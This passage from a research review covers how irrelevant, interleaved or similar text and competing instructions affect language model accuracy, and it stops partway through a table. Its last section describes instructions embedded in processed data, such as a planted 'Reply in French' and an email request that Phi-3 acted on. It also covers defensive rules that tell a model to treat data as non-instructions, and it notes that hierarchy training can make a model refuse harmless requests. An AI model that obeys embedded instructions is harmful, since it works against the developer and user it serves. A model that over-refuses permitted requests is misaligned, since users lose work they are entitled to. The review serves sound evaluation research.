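*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) introduced a test called Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation. Each of its 200 questions requires combining facts from several passages. In the interleaved condition, passages from unrelated documents come before, between and after the relevant ones, at three levels labelled 20%, 50% and 80%. Another condition puts all the unrelated passages first. A third adds neutral filler, such as sentences from old books, to make the prompt equally long.

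Gemini-2.0-Flash answered 85% of the questions correctly when it had only the relevant passages. With interleaved passages, its accuracy was 82% at the 20% level, 78% at 50% and 72% at 80%. It typically found two of the facts it needed but missed another. With neutral filler it scored 82%, so length alone does not explain the decline. Adapala attributes the rest to irrelevance, but the filler was irrelevant too. The interleaved passages may have lowered accuracy more because they looked more like material that could contain the answer.

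It is doubtful whether interleaving itself reduced accuracy. The model scored 72% with interleaved text at the 80% level and 78% when the irrelevant passages came first, but the confidence intervals of these scores overlap considerably. The paper's results table also gives no level for the 78%. If that figure is an average over all the levels, the comparable interleaved score is 77%.

The other four models provide little evidence. GPT-4o often ran out of space before giving its final answer. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B scored exactly 0% in every condition, even with only the relevant passages. When a 70-billion-parameter model scores zero on questions whose answers are in the prompt, it suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring, which required an exact match. Gemini's result is some evidence that a model can follow a text through long interruptions, but it comes from only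 one model, which is now old.

### Mixing the steps of several problems

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, mixed shorter pieces of text and found much larger losses. They gave five models (4 to 14 billion parameters) several problems at once and told them to answer only the question repeated at the end.

The problems come in three kinds. In the arithmetic problems, someone gains and loses objects over several lines. For example, Julia owns 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets back 19 and loses 10. In the chain problems, the model reads statements such as "Lutu becomes Nogu" and "Nogu becomes Yomubu" and has to trace the last substance back to the first. In the analogy problems, it has to work out from examples whether a code gains an exclamation mark, a hash sign or a pair of brackets. The names and numbers are invented, so the model can't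 answer from prior knowledge.

The researchers presented the lines in order, shuffled them within each problem, or shuffled them across all the problems. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Problem | In order | Shuffled within each problem | Shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.5% | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| Chains | 97.9% | 95.4% | 83.7% |
| Analogies | 49.7% | 29.0% | 18.5% |

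The last column measures the combined effect of interleaving and disordered lines, because shuffling across problems also disturbs the order within each one. Compared with the middle column, where only the lines within each problem were shuffled, mixing the problems together lowered accuracy by a further 21 points for arithmetic, 12 for chains and 10 or 11 for analogies. Gupta and colleagues did not include a cleaner test that mixed the problems but kept the lines of each in order.

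Adding other problems lowered arithmetic accuracy only slightly as long as the text of each problem was unbroken. In a related test, the models solved 89.3% of the arithmetic problems when each was given alone and 87.8% when each was given with nine others.

The models had the information needed to separate the problems. In the paper's examples, every line keeps a label such as [2.4], meaning the fourth line of the second problem, so a model could have restored the original text by sorting the lines by label. For the problem about Julia's tarts, it only had to find all of that problem's lines and ignore the rest, because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. The prompt allowed only a brief explanation before the answer, which left little room to write the lines out in order.

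Chains probably held up better because each line names the substance that the next line starts from, so a model can follow the names and ignore everything else. Larger models did this very well. Qwen3-14B fell only from 98.0% to 95.0% when the chains were mixed, while Qwen3-4B fell from 96.5% to 69.0%. Being larger did not prevent a big drop in arithmetic, where Qwen3-14B fell from 98.0% to 65.0%.

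The analogy result of 18.5% is below chance. The prompt lists the three possible rules, so picking one at random would be right about a third of the time. The low score suggests that examples from other problems led the models to the wrong rule, although some answers may only have had the wrong form.

### How people read interleaved passages

Gupta and colleagues expect people to find lines mixed across problems harder than lines shuffled within one problem, but they did not test any people. Ledoux and Gordon (2006) studied a milder kind of mixing in *Interruption-similarity effects during discourse processing*. They asked students to read pairs of four-sentence passages. In half of each student's pairs, the passages alternated sentence by sentence, so a story about buying a puppy might alternate with one about a running team. In the other half, students read one whole passage and then the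 other.

Each passage was either a story or a textbook excerpt about history. The students read one sentence at a time, pressing a key to continue, and then judged statements about the passages as true or false. In the first experiment, a plus sign marked every sentence of the second passage, while the second experiment had no marks. Each experiment had 64 students.

The table gives the reading time for the first sentence of the second passage, in milliseconds per word, and the accuracy of the answers. For the second experiment, which had two questions per pair, the accuracy is for the first question.

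| Experiment | Types of passage | Time, one after the other | Time, interleaved | Accuracy, one after the other | Accuracy, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With marks | Same | 337 | 381 | 81% | 80% |
| With marks | Different | 336 | 353 | 84% | 82% |
| Without marks | Same | 330 | 382 | 84% | 78% |
| Without marks | Different | 346 | 364 | 83% | 82% |

Interleaving slowed the students down but had little effect on their answers. When the passages were of the same type, they read this sentence 13% more slowly in the first experiment and 16% more slowly in the second. When the types differed, they read it about 5% more slowly. Similarity made a difference only at this point. Interleaving also slowed their reading of the rest of the second passage, but by about the same amount whether or not the types matched.

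Accuracy fell significantly only on the first question, and only without the marks. Since guessing gives 50% on true-or-false questions, the fall from 84% to 78% is a loss of 6 of the 34 points above chance.

Earlier experiments, which Ledoux and Gordon review, had also found that interruptions slow reading more than they impair understanding. In 1981, Glanzer, Dorfman and Kaplan put sums or a counting task between the sentences of a paragraph. Readers took longer over the next sentence but answered questions equally well. In 1984, Glanzer, Fischer and Dorfman got similar results with interleaved passages. Repeating the last sentence or two from before the interruption removed the delay, while a reminder of the topic did not. They concluded that readers need to keep the exact wording of recent sentences in memory. Fischer and Glanzer found support for this in 1986. In continuous text, people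 read sentences linked by pronouns and conjunctions faster than unlinked ones, but after an interruption they read the linked sentences more slowly.

Ledoux and Gordon argue that exact wording cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not explain why interrupting a text with another of the same type should be worse. They favour a theory by Ericsson and Kintsch, in which skilled readers store the meaning of a text in long-term memory and use cues in the next sentence to retrieve it. Similar texts are harder to store and retrieve separately.

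Of these experiments, McNamara and Kintsch's from 1996 is the closest to word-by-word mixing, since it interrupted some sentences in the middle. An interruption delayed readers by about 0.4 seconds when it came between sentences, and by about 1.5 seconds when it came in the middle of a sentence in a difficult text. The interruptions did not affect their recall of the text. But these readers had only one break in a sentence, whereas the mixtures in UnMixBench can change source at every word.

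Interleaved texts were harder to follow when they were similar, both for these students and for the model that He and colleagues trained, but the causes may differ. The students could not look back at earlier sentences, so they had to remember one passage while reading the other. A transformer's attention can reach every earlier token in its context, so its difficulty with similar texts is more likely to come from selecting the wrong words than from losing earlier ones.

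## How does irrelevant or similar text change a model's answers?

Extra text can change a model's answer by making the input longer, by adding unrelated content, or by resembling the information the question asks for. An ordinary distractor does all three. Adding "The nurse moved to Lisbon in June" to the passage about the doctor lengthens the passage, introduces another person and supplies a second city that a model could mistake for the answer. Researchers have had to write very artificial texts to separate these effects.

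### Early tests

Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the Noise*, gave models a relevant fact and a sentence with a gap that the fact should help fill, then added distracting sentences. The distractors disrupted the predictions of models that had seemed to use the fact in simple contexts, especially when the distractors were similar in meaning to the relevant text. They concluded that the models relied largely on superficial cues in the context.

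In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models were substantially less accurate on arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant information. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, review work from 2024 showing that irrelevant passages can worsen the answers of models that look up documents before answering, unless developers train the models to handle such passages.

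These experiments showed that extra text can make a model's answers worse, but they couldn't fully explain why. For example, an irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem often contains a number, and a model may use that number because it looks like part of the calculation.

### The effect of length

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. They split each problem into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. In one task, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the model has to add three of them. The other problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval (a set of short programming exercises).

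The first filler was text from essays by the programmer Paul Graham. To check that the models could still find the evidence, the researchers asked them in a separate run to recite the evidence and question, and accepted only exact copies. Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral-7B still recited 99% of the lists of variables but got only 2% of the sums right, down from 68%.

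Retrieval was not always perfect, despite the paper's title. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral's rate of exact recitation on MMLU fell by 28.9 points. Reciting the evidence correctly also doesn't prove that a model used it to solve the problem, because the model did the two tasks in separate runs.

Essays add content as well as length, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. In another test, they moved the whitespace in front of the evidence to keep the evidence and question together. Finally, they put filler back between the two but masked it so the model could not attend to it. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

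| Model and task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace in front | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums of variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, sums of variables | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
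| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Essays lowered scores more than whitespace did in every row, so unrelated content has an effect beyond its length. Keeping the evidence next to the question reduced the loss in all but one row, so the distance between them matters too. But even with whitespace in front, the models lost between 7 and 20 points.

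Du and colleagues conclude that input length itself hurts performance, but their controls suggest that length may do harm only by increasing the distances between tokens and by adding tokens that compete for attention. Llama and Mistral use rotary encoding, so only the distances between tokens should matter. Masked filler increases the distance between the evidence and the question. Whitespace placed before both leaves that distance unchanged but gives the model thousands of extra tokens to attend to. If the filler were both masked and placed in front, a rotary model should compute almost the same thing as it does for the short prompt, but the researchers did not test this combination.

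Some of the differences are hard to interpret. Llama's performance dropped more on every task with masked filler than with visible whitespace in the same place, even though masking removes a possible distraction. This may be because a long gap that attention can't reach is unlike normal text. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

Commercial models did much better with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, and still got all the sums right. Gemini-2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. But the Claude model's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers may have been in the wrong format.

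Shortening the prompt can recover much of the lost accuracy. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant text, then gave it the copy in a new prompt without the filler essays. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of filler, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Mistral could evidently extract the information it needed from the long prompt, but used it much better once the filler was gone. GPT-4o, which had less to recover, gained at most 4 points from the same method on questions about sets of documents.

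### Nonsense before a question

Small changes in average accuracy, like GPT-4o's, can hide much larger changes on individual questions. Zhang and colleagues measured these by putting 10,000 tokens of nonsense before each question. They made pseudo-words such as "grfogdm" from three to eight random letters, discarded any that were common in English, and assembled ten passages from the rest. The passages had almost no words in common with the questions.

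The questions came from four sets. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many fields, and SimpleQA asks for short facts. The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. They switched extended reasoning off, except in two models that don't allow this, where they set it to the lowest level.

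Each model answered every question 20 times without nonsense and twice after each of the ten passages. The change for question $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

where $s_{i0}$ is the model's probability of answering correctly without extra text, $s_{ij}$ is its probability after passage $j$, and $M$ is the number of passages. Instability is the average size of the change over all $N$ questions, ignoring its direction:

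$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the 10% of questions where the extra text did the most harm.

Suppose accuracy on four questions changes by +0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0. The mean change is 0, so accuracy looks stable, but instability is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2. The worst 10% of four questions rounds up to one question, so worst-tail degradation is 0.4.

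Both measures can be above zero even when the nonsense has no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance alone. Instability counts these differences in either direction, and choosing the worst questions selects those where chance lowered the results most.

Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise using only the answers to prompts without nonsense. They drew random samples from these answers to stand for both conditions, calculated the two measures, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then subtracted the averages from the observed scores. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this lowered measured instability from 4.6 to 2.4 points and worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0. They also chose the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. This nearly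 always gave slightly higher estimates than the subtraction did, so the correction does not seem to exaggerate the harm.

The table gives the corrected results for two of the question sets, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | GPQA: mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
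| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

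GPT-5.5's mean accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four sets. Across all the models, instability reached 13.6 points and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2. Mean accuracy clearly missed changes in GPT-4.1's answers on MMLU-Pro, where it stayed the same while instability was 4.3 points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the highest instability, on GPQA, but its mean accuracy also rose by 8.5 points there, so the average reflected much of the change.

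Instability also misses some changes because the calculation averages over the ten passages first. If one passage makes a correct answer more likely and another makes it less likely, the two effects can cancel out.

### Which questions change?

The affected questions were mostly different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. When the researchers listed the 50 questions each model lost most on, two models' lists shared about eight questions on average, compared with about five expected by chance. Each model's own changes were fairly consistent between two halves of its answers, so noise alone does not explain the differences between models.

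Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers tended to change more when the model was already uncertain, but the correlation was a modest 0.21, and uncertainty did not predict whether the change would improve or worsen the answer.

In some cases, a small disturbance seems to have been enough to change an already precarious answer. When asked to calculate 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 first chose "19" both with and without nonsense. Without nonsense, it then calculated 20 and corrected itself, but with nonsense it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. On another question, which asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, the model wrongly chose Z without nonsense but correctly chose E with it.

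Even ten tokens of nonsense caused measurable instability. Longer passages generally caused more, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped rising at 100 tokens. Length also affected which questions changed. GPT-5.4's changes after ten tokens correlated at 0.59 with its changes after 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with its changes after 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues also tried random real tokens, web pages and earlier questions with answers. The earlier questions caused the most instability in GPT-5.4, probably because they looked most like the task. The changes caused by different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro, so the different texts affected some of the same questions.

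Ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers, so almost any edit to a prompt might do the same, as Tran's swaps of easily confused words did. Comparing nonsense with an equally short, harmless addition, such as a greeting, would show how much of the instability is specific to irrelevant text.

Working through a problem before answering made the models more stable. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, but raising the level from medium to high did not reduce its worst-tail degradation further. On SimpleQA, the step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation only from 11.8 to 7.6 points, probably because working in steps lets a model check a calculation but not a remembered fact.

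Training can increase instability while it improves accuracy. After further training to follow requests and hold conversations, Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Part of the increase in degradation could be due to the better model having more correct answers to lose.

### Text that resembles the answer

Similar text can contain a plausible wrong answer, which nonsense can't. Hong and colleagues distinguish irrelevant content, which is unrelated to the question, from distractors, which are on the same topic as the answer but don't answer the question. In one test, a long document included a sentence saying that the best writing advice its author had received from a college classmate was to write every week. The researchers wrote four distractors: a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice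 from a high school classmate, and advice the author no longer thought was the best.

A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four together lowered it further. One sentence adds very little to a document of many thousands of tokens, so the added length can't explain the loss. The harm grew as the document got longer, which suggests that length and similarity each worsen the other's effect.

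Of the distractors in one collection of documents, the advice from the high-school classmate lowered accuracy most. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

Hong and colleagues also varied how closely the answer sentence resembled the question. They wrote eight answer sentences for each question and measured their similarity to the question using vectors from five language models. Models found even the less similar sentences in short documents, but as the documents grew, accuracy fell faster on these than on the more similar ones. Models seem to find the answer more easily when it closely resembles the question, but other text that resembles the question misleads them.

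The evidence is less clear on whether an answer is harder to find when it resembles the whole document. Models found a sentence about search software more easily than one about writing among Paul Graham's essays, but the corresponding difference among research papers was minimal. The distractor tests used only one answer sentence and four handwritten distractors for each topic. Chroma sells software that finds relevant passages for models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts cause problems.

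### Keeping track of the latest value

Distractors are hardest to ignore when they were once the correct answer. Wang and Sun (2025) tested this in *Unable to Forget* with PI-LLM, a test in which a model reads a long list of categories and values. The entries might include "visual art: Pollock", later "visual art: Basquiat" and finally "visual art: seascape". The model must give the last value for each category, here "seascape". Prior knowledge doesn't help because the values are random words from each category.

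The list mixed together 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 values, and the same category never appeared twice in a row. Psychologists call this kind of difficulty proactive interference, meaning that earlier information disrupts the recall of later information.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per category, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Larger models stayed more accurate. At 400 values, the models with more than 150 billion parameters were still fairly accurate, while all but one of those with 50 to 150 billion scored close to zero.

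When there were few updates, the wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest update. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the list. With the most updates, models increasingly left categories out or gave values that were not in the list. The answers that repeated old values are good evidence of interference, but the omissions and values from outside the list suggest a more general breakdown.

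More updates also make the list longer, so Wang and Sun ran two further tests to separate length from interference. Each category had either 125 or 350 values in both tests. In the first, they varied the number of categories in the list from 1 to 46 and asked about all of them. In the second, they kept all 46 categories in the list but asked about only some. Accuracy fell in almost the same way in both tests as they asked about more categories. Models that had to report only two categories were therefore about as accurate with all 46 in the list as with just those two, although the list was 23 times as long. This is strong evidence that length is not the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

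Old values alone may not explain the errors. In the second test, every category had the same number of old values however many categories the model had to report, yet Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two categories to less than 5% with 46. Old values did harm mainly when the model had to report many categories at once. A more direct test would keep the input length and the number of categories in the question fixed, and replace some of those categories' old values with entries for other categories.

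Accuracy also fell when the values were longer. With 20 updates and values made of ten joined words, every model fell below 40%. Wang and Sun infer that old values, extra categories and longer values all use up one limited capacity, similar to human working memory. But longer values are also harder to copy exactly, and similar curves can have different causes.

Telling the models to forget earlier values helped little, and their errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a question about the values so far, with an invented reply, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini-2.0-Flash then did about as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. Extended reasoning had reduced the effect of nonsense, but it brought no improvement in three of the four comparisons here.

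### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used almost the same task but also asked for the first value in each category. Asking for the first value tests for retroactive interference, in which later information disrupts recall of earlier information. They compared 39 models on lists with 3, 10, 50, 100, 200 or 300 values for each of 46 categories.

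With three values, the models averaged 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 24.6% on first values and 3% on latest values. To summarize each model's results, Chattaraj and Raj calculated the area under its accuracy curve:

$$\text{endurance} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\, d\left(\log_{10}(N+1)\right)$$

$A(N)$ is the percentage of correct answers with $N$ values per category, and a perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, by an average of 69.5 points. The gap was 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 (178.4 against 170.3) and 164.4 points for the reasoning model o1 (186.4 against 22.0).

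The result for o1 is suspicious. A model that got everything right with three values per category and everything wrong at the other five levels would score exactly 22.0, if the curve consists of straight lines between the tested levels. If o1's score arose this way, it recalled all the first values from a list of 13,800 entries but none of the latest values from a list of 460. That would be very odd, and a misunderstood instruction or a scoring problem would be a more likely cause than interference. GPT-5's score of 186.4 on first values, the same as o1's, also looks wrong, because GPT-5's accuracy at the highest level was only 38%, which should limit its score to about 182.

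The question about first values is also easier for a reason unrelated to memory. The list starts with one value for each of the 46 categories, so a model can find every first value by reading the first 46 entries. The latest values are scattered among the updates. In a randomly mixed list, a model would need to read about the last 200 entries on average to find them all, and ignore the repeats. Ending the list with one value for each category would make the comparison fairer.

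The length of the list may also matter. The models' context windows, the most text they can process at once, ranged from 8,000 to 2 million tokens, and a list of 13,800 entries probably takes more than 60,000. If software cut off the end of a list that was too long, the model would lose the latest values and keep the first ones. Such a cut could not explain the gap in models whose windows can hold the whole list.

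Chattaraj and Raj argue that different mechanisms cause the two kinds of error. Model size accounted for 49% of the variation in scores on first values but only 6% on latest values. This conflicts with Wang and Sun, who found that larger models were better at recalling latest values. Some of the model sizes are uncertain because OpenAI has not published them for o1 or GPT-5.

The errors were fairly similar for the two kinds of question. When the question asked for first values, 50.8% of the errors gave no value and 46.0% gave another value from the right category. For latest values, the figures were 42.5% and 56.1%. A single mechanism could also produce this difference in proportions.

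### The comparison with human memory

According to Chattaraj and Raj, new information usually disrupts people's memory of old information more than the reverse, so the models show the opposite pattern. They did not test any people on the task, and they acknowledge that the human result depends on the experiment and can reverse after long exposure to the earlier material. A list with 299 old values before the latest one gives a reader that kind of exposure.

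The experiment was modelled on studies in which people learn one association for a word and then a second. The condition closest to those studies had three values per category, and there the models did equally well on both questions. A gap between the questions appeared only in much longer lists, so it is not clear that models and people would differ under comparable conditions.

Wang and Sun cite earlier research in which people's accuracy levelled off as the number of updates increased, and argue that people can discard old associations while models can't. But they report no human results on their own task, and few people could recall the latest value for each of 46 categories after hearing thousands of updates. As with the interleaved passages, people usually have to answer from memory, while the model still has the whole text.

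Models can recall a fact better when it is near the end of a list, provided later facts don't replace earlier ones. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) tested recall of single facts from a list, including facts about where people live. Models did best on facts near the beginning and end, as people often do. Pythia models of every size showed the advantage for early facts, but only some showed one for late facts.

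## Which instruction does a model follow when two compete?

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a document that contains the sentence "Reply in French". A company may have written it for its own staff, in which case it is just part of the text to summarize, or the user may have added it to get a summary in French. In both cases the model receives the same tokens, in the same context as the user's request.

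An instruction is harder to ignore than an ordinary distractor because it applies to the whole reply, whatever the document is about. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions that can appear almost anywhere in the input. The model therefore has to infer whether the person who wrote an instruction has authority over its reply.

A model can follow the wrong instruction even when no one intends harm. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the developer of a simulated email program told Phi-3 to summarize some emails and never to act on requests inside them. In one email, a man planning a team event asked the reader to confirm receipt, and Phi-3 sent the confirmation itself.

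### Clues to an instruction's authority

Chat software divides the context into messages and labels each with a role. The system message comes from the application's developer, user messages come from the person using it, and tool messages contain material such as search results. The labels are special tokens, and they affect the output only because the model has learned to respond to them. Zverev and colleagues contrast this with computer processors, which can mark an area of memory as not executable. Current language models have no such barrier between instructions and data.

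A model can also use an instruction's position, since people often change their minds and expect their latest request to replace an earlier one. Forceful wording, such as "You must always", may make an instruction seem more important. Specific instructions may also have an advantage. "Reply in French" specifies the language, which "Summarize this document" leaves open, so a French summary would satisfy both. Training gives models habits, such as writing mostly in lower case, that make some instructions easier to follow than others.

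### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described how OpenAI trained a model to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools. They wanted to stop users and outsiders from overriding a developer's instructions.

Under their rules, the model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A chatbot that sells cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks. But it should not follow an instruction that contradicts its task or is unrelated to it, such as a request to explain an equation from fluid dynamics. It should ignore such an instruction if it can, and otherwise refuse.

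To teach the first rule, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines". They put the pieces in messages of different rank and trained the model to reply as it would have to the whole request. When instructions were incompatible, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

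They made no exceptions for instructions inside text that a model is only supposed to process. If the system message says to summarize the user's text, the model should treat every instruction in it as part of the text to summarize. They also treated all instructions in web search results as incompatible, so a model that follows these rules would ignore "Reply in French" on a web page.

The ranking does not help if the user pastes the document below the request, because both then have the user label. The model has to rely on other clues, such as quotation marks or a heading that shows where the document starts.

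The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. It became much better at following the developer's instructions, including in situations unlike those in its training, but it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. Any such training carries this risk because a model could avoid every conflict by never following a user's instructions, which would make it useless. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level ranking and reports that earlier published methods stopped at three or four levels.

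### Separating instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues measured how much a model's behavior changes when the same request appears in its data instead of its instructions. Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 examples. In one, the task is to decide whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The text describes a product launch that met with indifference, and ends with "Tell me what a group of crows is called." If the reply contains the word "murder", the model has almost certainly answered the question about crows, because a description of the text's tone would not need the word.

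The researchers call such a word a witness. They run each example twice, once with the extra request among the instructions and once with it in the data, and calculate

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{witness appears only when the request is an instruction}}{\text{witness appears when the request is an instruction}}$$

where both quantities are numbers of examples. A second score, called utility, is the share of all examples in which the witness appears when the request is among the instructions. It serves as a control, because a model that can't name a group of crows will never say "murder", however badly it separates instructions from data.

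Suppose a model produces the witness in 80 of 100 examples when the request is an instruction, and in 60 of those 80 when the request is in the data. Its utility is 80% and its separation is 20/80, or 25%.

None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested achieved high separation between instructions and data. Rewording the prompts and fine-tuning the models either helped little or lowered utility. One prompt template for GPT-4 enclosed the task and the data in separate markers and explicitly told the model never to treat the data as instructions.

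The score leaves some behaviour unexplained. Phi-3 correctly called the text about the product launch negative, but then answered a question it should have left alone, adding that a group of crows is called a murder. Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B also called the text negative but did not mention crows. They may have treated the question as data or overlooked it. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into a model's architecture, uses the same score.

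### Conflicts between the system message and the user

SEP tests whether a model follows an instruction that it should treat as data. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested what happens when both instructions are meant for the model. They took 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added one of six pairs of contradictory constraints:

- English or French
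- all capitals or all lower case
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including or avoiding certain keywords
- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than two

Geng and colleagues put one constraint in the system message, and the task and the other constraint in the user message. Including the versions with the two constraints swapped, there were 1,200 examples. A program counted an answer as correct only if it met the constraint in the system message.

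They also tested each constraint on its own. In another condition, the system message introduced its constraint with "You must always follow this constraint". In a third, the prompt labelled the constraints and stated which had priority. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the user message stated the priority.

| Model | One constraint | Conflict, roles only | Conflict, "must always follow" | Conflict, labelled and ranked |
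|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 75.1 |

The models could follow each constraint on its own, so inability explains little of the drop. A model that ignored where the constraints came from and always wrote in lower case would be correct in half of the conflicts over capitals. Scores of 7% or 10% are far below that, so these models either favoured the user's constraint or met neither. When the conflict was between English and French, Qwen always followed the user.

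The experiment can't show whether the user label or the position caused this preference, because the user's constraint always came last, next to the task. Geng and colleagues repeated the task in the system message, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 54.2% but lowered GPT-4o's to 31.3%.

GPT-4o-mini scored almost as high with labelled and ranked constraints as with a single constraint. Most of these models could therefore prioritise one instruction over another when the prompt identified both, but they had much more trouble inferring the ranking from the roles. Model size also mattered more when the constraints had labels. Llama-3.1-70B beat the 8-billion-parameter version by 27 points with labels, compared with 7 with only roles.

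Stating the priority without labelling the constraints helped much less, and GPT-4o still scored only 46.9%. This may be partly because the instruction was worded like the paper's example, "Follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2 when they conflict", and without labels a model has to guess which constraint is which.

To measure the models' default preferences, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user message and gave neither priority. All six models favoured lower case over capitals and leaving keywords out. They also favoured longer texts when the length limit was given in sentences. When it was given in words, Qwen strongly preferred short texts and Llama-3.1-8B long ones. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of conflict brought inconsistent gains on the other two kinds.

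### The effects of position and wording

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of each task. In the first, a single user message contained all the instructions. In the second, the same instructions were split between messages with different roles but did not conflict. In the third, a lower-ranked message contained a conflicting instruction. The second version shows whether splitting the instructions is enough to cause errors.

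The table gives results for three of the nine tasks. In the first, the system message sets rules for the format of the reply and the user asks for a different format. In the second, the system message asks for the verbs in the user's text, while the user asks for something else, such as a Spanish translation. Scores for this task reflect both missing and wrongly included words. The third is a classification task.

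| Model | Format: one message | Format: split | Format: conflict | Verbs: one message | Verbs: conflict | Classification: one message | Classification: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 | 90.0 | 77.2 | 100 | 99.7 |
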